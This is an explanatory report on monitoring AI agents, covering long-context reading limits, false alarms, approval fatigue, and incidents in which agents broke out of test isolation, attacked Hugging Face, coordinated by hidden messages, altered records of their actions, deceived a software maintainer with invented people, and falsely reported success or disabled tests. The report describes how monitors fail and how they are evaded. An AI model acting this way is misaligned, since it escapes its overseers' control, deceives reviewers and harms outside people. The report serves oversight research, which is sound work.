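The figures come from the blog of CodingFleet, a software vendor. The comparison is also inexact, because Opus 4.6 was scored on the full million tokens, while the scores of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol are for texts half as long. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, suggested in September that OpenAI might have "vanquished" one of the field's continuing challenges.

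That may be right for finding a passage that the user has described. The score also rose from 36.6% to 96.3% within about six months, so the failures of small models in 2025 are a poor guide to what the best models can now find. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored less than half as much as the version before it, a drop that CodingFleet attributes to a deliberate trade-off in favour of honesty. A company that replaces its monitor with a newer model should therefore test how reliably the new model reads long records.

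Comparable figures for Anthropic's newest model are harder to find. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives the model's context window as a million tokens, about 1,500 pages, and ranks the model first on an index of nine tests. The index includes neither MRCR nor GraphWalks, another long-context test, so the ranking doesn't show how well the model would read those pages.

GraphWalks requires more than finding a passage. The model reads a long list of connections between coded points and has to trace them. According to Agentpedia, a site for developers, Anthropic reported these scores in 2026, on a scale to 100 that penalises both missing and wrong answers:

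| Task | Length in tokens | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search outwards from a point | 256,000 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| Search outwards from a point | 1 million | 68.1 | 79.4 |
| Find what leads directly to a point | 1 million | 83.3 | 97.5 |

On GraphWalks at a million tokens, Mythos 5 found direct connections almost perfectly but did much worse when it had to follow them further. Its score on the harder task also fell as the text grew. Chroma points out that a longer GraphWalks text describes a larger network, so the problem gets harder and the drop isn't due only to length. A longer transcript is also a harder problem, because more of the agent's actions may depend on one another.

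### From finding a passage to noticing danger

In May 2026, researchers found that frontier models acting as monitors overlook dangerous actions more often in long transcripts. High scores on retrieval tests don't rule this out, because in those tests the model is told what to find and it is always there. A monitor usually has to recognise a danger that nobody has described, and avoid flagging transcripts that are harmless.

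Sometimes the evidence is something the agent failed to do. For example, an agent may report a successful test that it never ran, and then no passage in the transcript shows the problem. Chroma notes that models also do worse as length increases on AbsenceBench, which tests whether they can recognise that a piece of text is missing.

Small errors also add up when a judgement depends on several passages. Suppose a monitor has a 96.3% chance of finding each relevant step in a plan, and its misses are independent. It would find every step of an eight-step plan about 74% of the time, and every step of a twenty-step plan about 47% of the time. This only illustrates the problem, because MRCR scores are not literally probabilities of this kind, and a monitor may need only a few of the steps to become suspicious.

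Reasoning effort also matters. OpenAI reports each model's best score across all levels of effort, so a company that runs its monitor at a lower level to save time or money can't assume it will read as reliably.

Dividing the transcript into pieces and giving each to a fresh copy of the monitor avoids much of the difficulty with length. Each copy also sees fewer similar passages that could distract it. But dividing the transcript can separate actions that are dangerous only in combination. Suppose an agent copies a password and later uses it, and the two actions fall at random places in a million-token transcript. If the company divides the transcript into 20 equal pieces, the chance that one copy of the monitor sees both actions is only 5%.

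The copies could pass notes to one another, but then the result depends on what each one writes down, much as it does with an agent's own summaries. OpenAI has introduced an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes during long coding sessions and search its earlier context windows for details the notes left out. A monitor with similar tools could read the record in pieces and return to the original when a later step needed checking. In the password example, once the monitor saw the agent use the password, it could search for where the agent got it. If the use looked routine, nothing would prompt the monitor to search.

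## Whether review can keep up with the volume of work

Even if a monitor could read any transcript perfectly, a company would still have to get through all of them and decide what to do about whatever the monitor flagged. A single run can be too long for one person to review. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a run in which an agent produced almost 13 million tokens, or about 9.75 million words, within six days. Reading that much at 250 words a minute would take a person 650 hours, or close to four months of full-time work.

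The run came from the tests by Kirgis and colleagues in which an agent had to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The main agent handed parts of the job 79 times to sub-agents, which it starts and instructs, and they produced 89% of the tokens. A reviewer who read only the main agent's output would save almost 580 hours but miss most of the work on the manuscript.

### Finding the passages that matter

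Transect is a free tool, developed mainly at UK AISI, that lays out a finished run on a timeline. Some facts on the timeline come straight from the record, such as how many tokens each turn used, when a sub-agent started and when a person stepped in. For the rest, a language model sorts the agent's outputs into categories the reviewer defined beforehand, such as debugging or writing up. Every label links to the passage it describes, so the reviewer can check it without searching the record.

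In the 13-million-token run, a model labelled each of the main agent's 580 outputs five times. Only two outputs ended up with the label "hypothesising", while writing and reviewing the manuscript took about three quarters of the tokens spent on new work. This fits the original study's criticism that the agents had few new ideas. A reviewer looking for the source of the ideas could start with those two passages instead of thousands of pages.

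The reviewer still has to decide whether the labels are right. All five readings agreed for 82% of the outputs, but a model can make the same mistake five times. Each output also gets only one label, so an idea in the middle of a long debugging message may go unlabeled. Pilditch and colleagues therefore treat a missing label as only weak evidence that the agent didn't do what the label describes.

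The labels for sub-agents are a bigger concern for a safety reviewer. By default, they describe what the main agent asked for, so a sub-agent that did something else would still have an innocent label. The agents also passed work to one another through shared files. The researchers found 922 cases in which one agent session opened a file that another had written, and the purpose of 558 of these remained unclear. Their case study shows what a reviewer can do with such a tool, but it doesn't measure how many hours the tool saves or how many dangerous actions it would reveal.

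### Rare dangers and frequent alarms

A company with thousands of agents can't have a person explore each run in this way, so it needs monitors to pick out the few that deserve attention. A monitor that checks every step has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps, and its mistakes are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 steps is then:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

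So a monitor that is right about 99.9% of harmless steps would still raise a false alarm in most tasks of that length. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports a higher error rate in practice, with an early version of the check wrongly blocking 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. At that rate, 1,000 checked actions would produce four false alarms on average, with a 98% chance of at least one.

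The same version missed 17% of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted, though Anthropic had only 52 examples. A stricter filter missed only 6.6% of them, but it wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. A false alarm in Claude Code usually does little harm, because the agent tries another way. But if every alarm stopped the work until a person replied, an agent running overnight would often be idle by morning.

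Alarms that people must review are a bigger problem when real danger is rare. Suppose 10 of 100,000 sessions are dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises about 1,010 alarms, of which 9 or 10 are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, reviewers spend about 168 hours on them. Because more than 99% of the alarms are false, reviewers may well stop expecting to find real danger.

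Improving the catch rate would hardly help, because the monitor already misses less than one dangerous session on average. The number of dangerous sessions and the false alarm rate matter far more:

| Dangerous sessions in 100,000 | Harmless sessions wrongly flagged | Total alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | about 1,010 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 0.01% | about 20 | 49% |
| 2,000 | 1% | about 2,880 | 66% |

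The last row is close to a measured rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study of 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce, found severe cases of evading a monitor in about 2% of sessions and of overselling success in about 2%. If a company counts behaviour like this as dangerous, most of its alarms will be real and the difficulty will be acting on so many. The first row is a better guide for a company looking for a scheming model's one serious attempt.

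Measured alarm rates vary just as widely. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking in agents' records but raised three false alarms for every two real catches.

OpenAI has had a much lower false alarm rate than the 1% in the example. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, its system reviewed tens of millions of internal coding transcripts in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from the company's own red-team tests. It raised no alerts at the highest level. At a 1% false alarm rate, just 20 million transcripts would have produced 200,000 false alarms.

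People can properly review a thousand alerts in five months, but that count doesn't show how many incidents the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but people had already noticed those incidents.

Companies can also put a second, more careful monitor between the first one and the reviewers. If it dismisses 95% of the false alarms in the example and keeps 95% of the real ones, the 1,010 alarms fall to about 59, nine of them real, and the reviewers need ten hours instead of 168. The gain depends on the two monitors making different mistakes, and two copies of one model often make the same ones.

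### What rereading costs

To judge one step, a monitor may need to know what the agent did hundreds of steps earlier. The simplest way to make sure of this is to have it reread the whole record after every step. Suppose the agent adds 500 tokens a step for 1,000 steps. The finished record has 500,000 tokens, but the monitor reads 500 tokens after the first step, 1,000 after the second, and so on:

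500 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 250,250,000

It has read about 250 million tokens, or 500 times the length of the record. If the agent works for twice as many steps, the record becomes twice as long, but the number of tokens read quadruples.

A monitor has much less to read if it waits longer between readings. One that rereads everything after every 50 steps reads about 5 million tokens in total. But the model can then take as many as 49 steps unchecked, which is too many if one of them could send the company's data to an outside computer.

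Providers can also cache text, which means storing the results of processing it so that a model can reread it more cheaply. Transect counts cached tokens separately from new work. If cached text costs a tenth as much as new text, rereading the record after every step costs as much as reading 25 million new tokens, which is still fifty times the cost of reading the record once.

An agent that keeps its full history in its context has a similar expense, because the model rereads that history each time it writes. A monitor that also rereads everything, at the same price per token, would therefore roughly double what the company pays for reading. Many companies might accept that for work on live systems but not for every small fix to a web page.

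### Parts, summaries and samples

A person would need 25 hours to read the 500,000-token record once. Three common methods reduce this time, and each loses something different.

Dividing the record into parts spreads the work among reviewers but doesn't reduce the total. Twenty reviewers, human or AI, could each read 25,000 tokens, which would take a person 75 minutes. But they may miss two actions that are dangerous only together if the actions are in different parts. Transect sends its judge up to 40 excerpts at a time, along with the label of the preceding phase. This provides a little context, but the label gives little detail about what happened in that phase.

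Summaries save a human reviewer the most time. A 5,000-token summary takes 15 minutes to read, although something has to read the whole record first to write it. The reviewer then sees only what the summariser selected as important, and accurate summaries are hard to write, as Wentworth argues about much larger records. Excerpts can't misstate what the agent wrote, but they can leave out a decisive sentence. Transect's standard method for dividing a run into phases shows the judge at most 300 characters of a message, about 50 words.

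Random sampling saves time without requiring anyone to judge which steps are important. A reviewer who reads 5% of the steps needs 75 minutes and has a 5% chance of seeing any particular step. If the agent does something 60 times, the reviewer has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sampling is therefore good at finding habits, such as skipping tests, but usually misses a single theft.

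Sampling also can't easily confirm that a monitor misses as little as its developer believes. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen sessions that the monitor didn't flag, and all of them are harmless. The reviewers can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the unflagged sessions are dangerous. If there are 99,000 unflagged sessions, almost 300 could still be dangerous, whereas the monitor in the earlier example should miss at most one. To measure the catch rate for rare attacks, a company has to plant some itself, as Apollo Research did with auto mode, and the result covers only the kinds of attack that someone thought of.

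Which runs a reviewer reads can bias the review. If a user doesn't specify which attempts at a task to analyse, Transect picks the earliest successful one. That makes sense for learning how an agent solved a problem, but a safety reviewer would also want to read the failed attempts, in which the agent may have tried something it shouldn't have.

### Asking a person to approve each action

A company can avoid reviewing long records by asking the user about each risky action as it comes up. The requests are short, but there are many of them. Anthropic found that Claude Code's users approved 93% of requests in an early count and 97% in a later one. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and the approval rate alone can't show whether users are paying attention.

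Other behaviour suggests that many people would rather not be asked for permission. Anthropic reports that by August 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. In a separate Anthropic study reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%.

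Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Singapore AISI thinks this suggests that oversight changes form with experience instead of disappearing. That is plausible, but users can interrupt only if they are watching, and they may do so after the damage has happened.

People supervising an agent still approve many actions they didn't ask for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 proposed actions went beyond the task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on all 18 actions blocked about 60% of those seven. They spent an average of 142 seconds on the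 full set, or about eight seconds per action.

For a second group, a model approved the routine actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. The participants still approved those seven 46% of the time, slightly more often than the group that decided on every action. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and later approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Yan added more people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so its result is less certain.

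These people did distinguish between actions. In the first group, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post that the user was travelling. Many of the actions were arguably helpful, and no real money or messages were at stake. The study is therefore better evidence that people's judgement of what is acceptable differs from the limits of the task than that they can't recognise danger. For a company the effect can be the same, because a correct warning doesn't stop an action if the person who receives it approves the action anyway.

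The testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, while Yan's first group blocked 60%. The two studies differ in many ways, but Yan's participants considered only 18 requests, each in plain language that named the data, the recipient or the sum of money. Anthropic's testers became less careful as they reviewed more requests.

This suggests asking users to approve fewer, larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some of those rejections surely have nothing to do with safety, since people also reject plans when they want a different design, but they do show that people read plans. Singapore AISI lists plan review among the alternatives to simple approval, along with flagging irreversible actions and letting users redirect an agent partway through its work.

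*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners already combine several kinds of oversight. They set limits in advance, watch the agent work or review the result afterwards, depending on the risk and how much time they have. The study also warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A company therefore shouldn't treat a long history of approvals as permission to stop asking.

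### Cheaper reading and more to read

Having a model read long records is quickly getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, if rereading the 500,000-token record after every step costs $250 today, equally good reading would cost about $19 in a year and $1.50 in two.

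When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, it had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI to analyse the evidence (Hall and Thompson, 2026, *How reliably can AI audit AI?*). OpenAI eventually let it process 400 million tokens a minute, about as fast as 1.2 million people can read. At Epoch's rate of price decline, the same analysis would cost around $31,000 a year later, but the investigators would still have to decide whether to trust the results.

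The 13-fold figure may not apply exactly to monitoring. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in practice, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. One reader of the Epoch article argued that the price of finished work will fall much more slowly because it also includes retries, checks and the person who signs it off. The fall also slows with time, from 75-fold a year when AI first reaches a level of performance to 4.7-fold two years later, so a company that uses an older, trusted model as its monitor may see its costs fall more slowly. A company that wants a monitor as capable as its newest agent has to keep paying for the newest models.

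As AI gets cheaper, it produces more work to review. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives an upper bound of nearly 2 billion agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models.

If the volume of records grows 4.6-fold in a year while the price of machine reading falls 13-fold, reading everything once costs about a third as much as the year before. If the price falls 5-fold, the cost hardly changes. The cost can rise if the extra volume comes from longer tasks and the monitor rereads everything after each step. A task with 4.6 times as many steps then needs about 21 times as much reading, so monitoring it costs about 60% more even after a 13-fold fall in price. Companies can avoid this by rereading less often, so the price of machine reading probably won't prevent them from monitoring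 their agents.

Human reviewers' time is harder to find. With the same monitor and 4.6 times as many sessions, the 1,010 alarms in the earlier example become about 4,650, and the 168 hours of review become 774. To keep the reviewers' work constant, the company would have to reduce its false alarm rate at least 4.6-fold every year without missing more real dangers. Improving the monitor might achieve that for a while. If the monitor doesn't improve that fast, the company has to hire more reviewers, give its agents fewer permissions, or leave some alarms unread.

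## What agents have done in use and what outside reviewers found

By July 2026, OpenAI was using models to monitor the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents and many of its training runs. It hadn't switched those monitors on for some of its safety tests, and during those tests its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic also found that agents had acted against real people or systems during tests. In ordinary coding sessions, researchers have found milder misbehaviour, such as agents reporting success they hadn't achieved.

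### The Hugging Face incident

The tests measured how well models could exploit security flaws. OpenAI reduced safeguards for them to see what the models could do, and intended each agent to work alone without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this isolation had already failed during training. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal server, and two weeks later an agent reached the internet.

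An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use crashed the server. OpenAI's security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The leaders of that response didn't know how much the agents had been communicating. OpenAI restarted the tests, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to exchange messages.

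Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research counted roughly 1,200 agents that had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging system. Some copied private test data into a public dataset. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Agents then returned to OpenAI's network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

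Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Three days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual use of credentials on the internal server, and the next day OpenAI connected the two events. The alert came 68 days after the first note and eight days after agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers.

OpenAI reports that its current monitors of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made these monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the ones it had in early July might not have done as well. OpenAI also found that running a model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could reduce its tendency to attack infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. Both results support the case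 for control, since they suggest that precautions OpenAI already used elsewhere could have prevented much of the damage.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule will sometimes interrupt harmless work, but it prevents a slow review from leaving a dangerous agent running.

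OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". Its response gives some support to Kulveit's view that companies change more after public damage than after quiet discoveries, since what OpenAI's staff saw in May had led to little change.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and some of those 198 were impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, 93% were among these 198. Within hours, the agents had found how to produce the required answers without doing the tasks. But a published paper about the test led them to believe that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

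OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing.

This is reward hacking. It also fits what Højmark and colleagues mean by reward-seeking, because the agents reasoned about their grader and acted on what they thought it would reward. OpenAI found that complicated cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating.

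Over-eagerness explains less of this behaviour, because an over-eager agent misjudges what its user would accept, whereas many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, paused, and then continued after another agent posted "GO", as if that agent could give it permission. Others refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

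The evidence for scheming is weak. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small alterations. But in every case the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, though a model with a secret plan would have had good reason to disguise it.

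That is only partly reassuring, because a falsified record can mislead a human reviewer whatever the agent's motive. The agents' cooperation also weakens the argument that reward-seekers would be easier to control than schemers, which assumes that copies with different interests would have trouble working together. In July, hundreds of copies with different tasks divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. Some of those that took the risk had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their own scores.

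The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. They couldn't run the main model, and they relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read most of the record. Their agreement with OpenAI also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Their findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents were trying to do that week, but much weaker evidence of what the same model would do with a different goal.

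### Incidents at UK AISI and Anthropic

A week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, UK AISI found that agents had misused internet access it had deliberately given them. It had asked seven models to solve simulated hacking challenges and had turned off the developers' filters against misuse. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

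Mythos 5 overstepped in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs weren't independent. One agent did most of the overstepping in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. UK AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented the agents from succeeding.

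Through general security monitoring, UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July and stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and there was no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions.

This case comes closer to scheming than the one at OpenAI because the agent deceived people and tried to hide what it had done. But the deception served its assigned task, and UK AISI reports no sign of a longer-term aim. Faulty instructions had led some agents to believe that they couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. UK AISI can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were affecting real people. An agent that knowingly deceives real people is much more worrying than one that thinks they were invented for a simulation,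 which may only be careless.

UK AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and made three changes before resuming them. It now controls internet access more tightly and monitors tests while they run, and it has reconsidered how it designs them, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The new safeguards restrict deployment and add monitoring, two kinds of control that UK AISI had previously thought it could relax. It acknowledged that it had once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

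Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests built by an outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but through human error it was connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in July. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR.

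Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring given how wide the search was, though Claude was reviewing the work of other Claude models and may share their blind spots. The seven-month delay is less reassuring, because it shows that a company can keep a complete record without knowing what is in it.

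People disagree about how much the incidents reveal about Claude. According to a critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later withdrew from that position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. The misconfiguration explains how Claude could reach real systems, but it doesn't settle whether a well-aligned model should have noticed that they were real and stopped.

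In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that Anthropic has been partly lucky to avoid an incident as severe as OpenAI's. This is Benton's personal judgement, but the January case supports it, because chance rather than a monitor determined how much damage Claude did before anyone noticed.

### How often coding agents mislead their users

All these incidents happened in hacking tests, where developers had removed safeguards and asked agents to break into systems. They give little idea of how often an agent misbehaves when someone asks it to fix a bug. Transluce's study of about 8,600 real sessions is better evidence on that, and it avoids the problem of models recognising a test.

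Zhang looked for two kinds of misbehaviour. An agent oversells success if it makes misleading or overconfident statements about its work, such as calling an unfinished task done. It evades monitoring if it weakens a check or review without the user's permission. In one session, an agent that had to convert a set of tests deleted one that it couldn't get to work, then said it had converted the tests.

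A language model classified each session using written rules. Zhang's team gave Claude Fable a plain description of each behaviour and some annotated examples, had it draft detailed rules, and corrected them by hand. The judging model recorded whether each behaviour was present, whether the decision was difficult, and whether the case was severe. A case counted as severe if the misbehaviour was blatant and persistent, showed evidence of malicious intent, or had significant consequences, such as unreviewed code going straight to a live product.

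The sessions came from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff, with very different results:

| Sessions | Severe overselling | Severe evasion of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 1.8% of 4,788 | 1.9% of 4,990 |
| Transluce's own | 0.1% of 3,627 | 0.0% of 3,671 |

The figure of about 2% therefore covers only the public sessions. Across both collections, severe overselling occurred in about 1.1% of sessions. The rate may have been lower among Transluce's staff because they used different models, gave clearer instructions or set easier tasks, but the study can't separate these explanations. Zhang also warns against comparing models, because each was used in a different, non-random set of sessions.

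With 4,788 sessions, the 95% margin of sampling error on a rate of 1.8% is about 0.4 percentage points. Mistakes by the judging model could matter more. If it wrongly marked one honest session in 200 as severe, about 24 of the roughly 86 severe cases would be false, and the true rate would be 1.3%. The judge found almost no severe cases in Transluce's own sessions, which suggests that it makes such mistakes less often than that. The team also designed the rules to avoid false alarms in severe cases, which makes it more likely that the judge missed some. Severe overselling probably happens in about one or two of every hundred sessions like those in SWE-chat, and perhaps far less often elsewhere.

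Most of this behaviour doesn't look like scheming. Zhang took the idea for the study from Greenblatt's account of "apparent success-seeking", in which an agent creates a false impression that its work went well. An agent might do this because training rewarded reports that sounded successful. But some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it, so carelessness can't explain every case. If 1.8% of sessions produce a seriously misleading report, a company that runs 10,000 sessions a day would get about 180 such reports daily, most of them probably about small matters.

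### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in its own models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to its blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the new rating with separate claims: the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, they are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and the company's safeguards would probably stop much of the harm from the kinds of misalignment that remain.

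In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on the safeguards and the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In March, a METR test of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents had also found weaknesses.

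METR thus relied mostly on the simplest safety argument that Shah and colleagues describe, that a model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried. The evidence for that argument is somewhat thin. In June, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that had defeated every public model METR had tested, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities from the tests alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model had chosen poor measures of success in a more open-ended task, and Anthropic had provided a little more evidence for that judgment.

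By November, the safety margin looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, Anthropic has less time than before to establish a better reason for the risk to be low.

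The October review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without examining the models or the monitoring. Their doubts about the report's methods are therefore more useful than their agreement that the risk is low, because a careful reader can find a gap in an argument without access to the models but would need that access to confirm that nothing is wrong with them.

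### Claude Mythos 5.2 and suspicion of tests

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November and again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on a test in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what they can reach. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which took most of the actions in UK AISI's incident.

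A fall from 39% to 3.1% would be a large improvement if the new model behaved the same way outside tests. But Mythos 5.2 also stated more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

The difficulty is that a test measures a mixture of two rates:

measured rate = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

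Here *s* is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, *a* is how often it misbehaves in those, and *b* is how often it misbehaves in the rest. If suspicion makes no difference, *a* and *b* are both 3.1%. If the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, *b* would be about 6% if *s* were 50%, 31% if *s* were 90%, and 78% if *s* were 96%, the rate at which a pre-release version considered that it might be in a test during UK AISI's testing.

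The last figure is an extreme case, not an estimate. The 96% comes from different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily believe that it is. Opus 5.5 gives some reason for optimism because it did almost as well while voicing less suspicion, which suggests that a Claude model can score well here without being quite so suspicious. The example shows that the same low score is compatible with very different behaviour in real use.

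Anthropic could compare the scenarios in which the model expressed suspicion with those in which it didn't. That would help, but the model may have suspicions it doesn't write down. Records of ordinary work, like those Zhang used, are a useful check, although they contain few opportunities to do serious harm.

Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. A model that suspects it is being watched in an alignment test has a reason to be careful, but one that thinks everything in a hacking exercise is simulated has less reason to hold back. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude had been told that everything around it was simulated. Training a model never to mention tests wouldn't solve either problem, because the model could still act on its suspicion, and reviewers would lose one of the few signs of it.

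### Who may check a developer

Nearly everything outsiders know about these models depends on the companies' permission. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, and often share a single connection with strict limits on use. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side." Wijk and colleagues write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

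The terms of access vary widely. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) came from a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part voluntarily. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the October review, though it made no redactions. For METR's November assessment of how AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company provided much more private data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that there had been redactions. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence they can't see. That is better than trusting the company's judgement, but other researchers can check little of the work.

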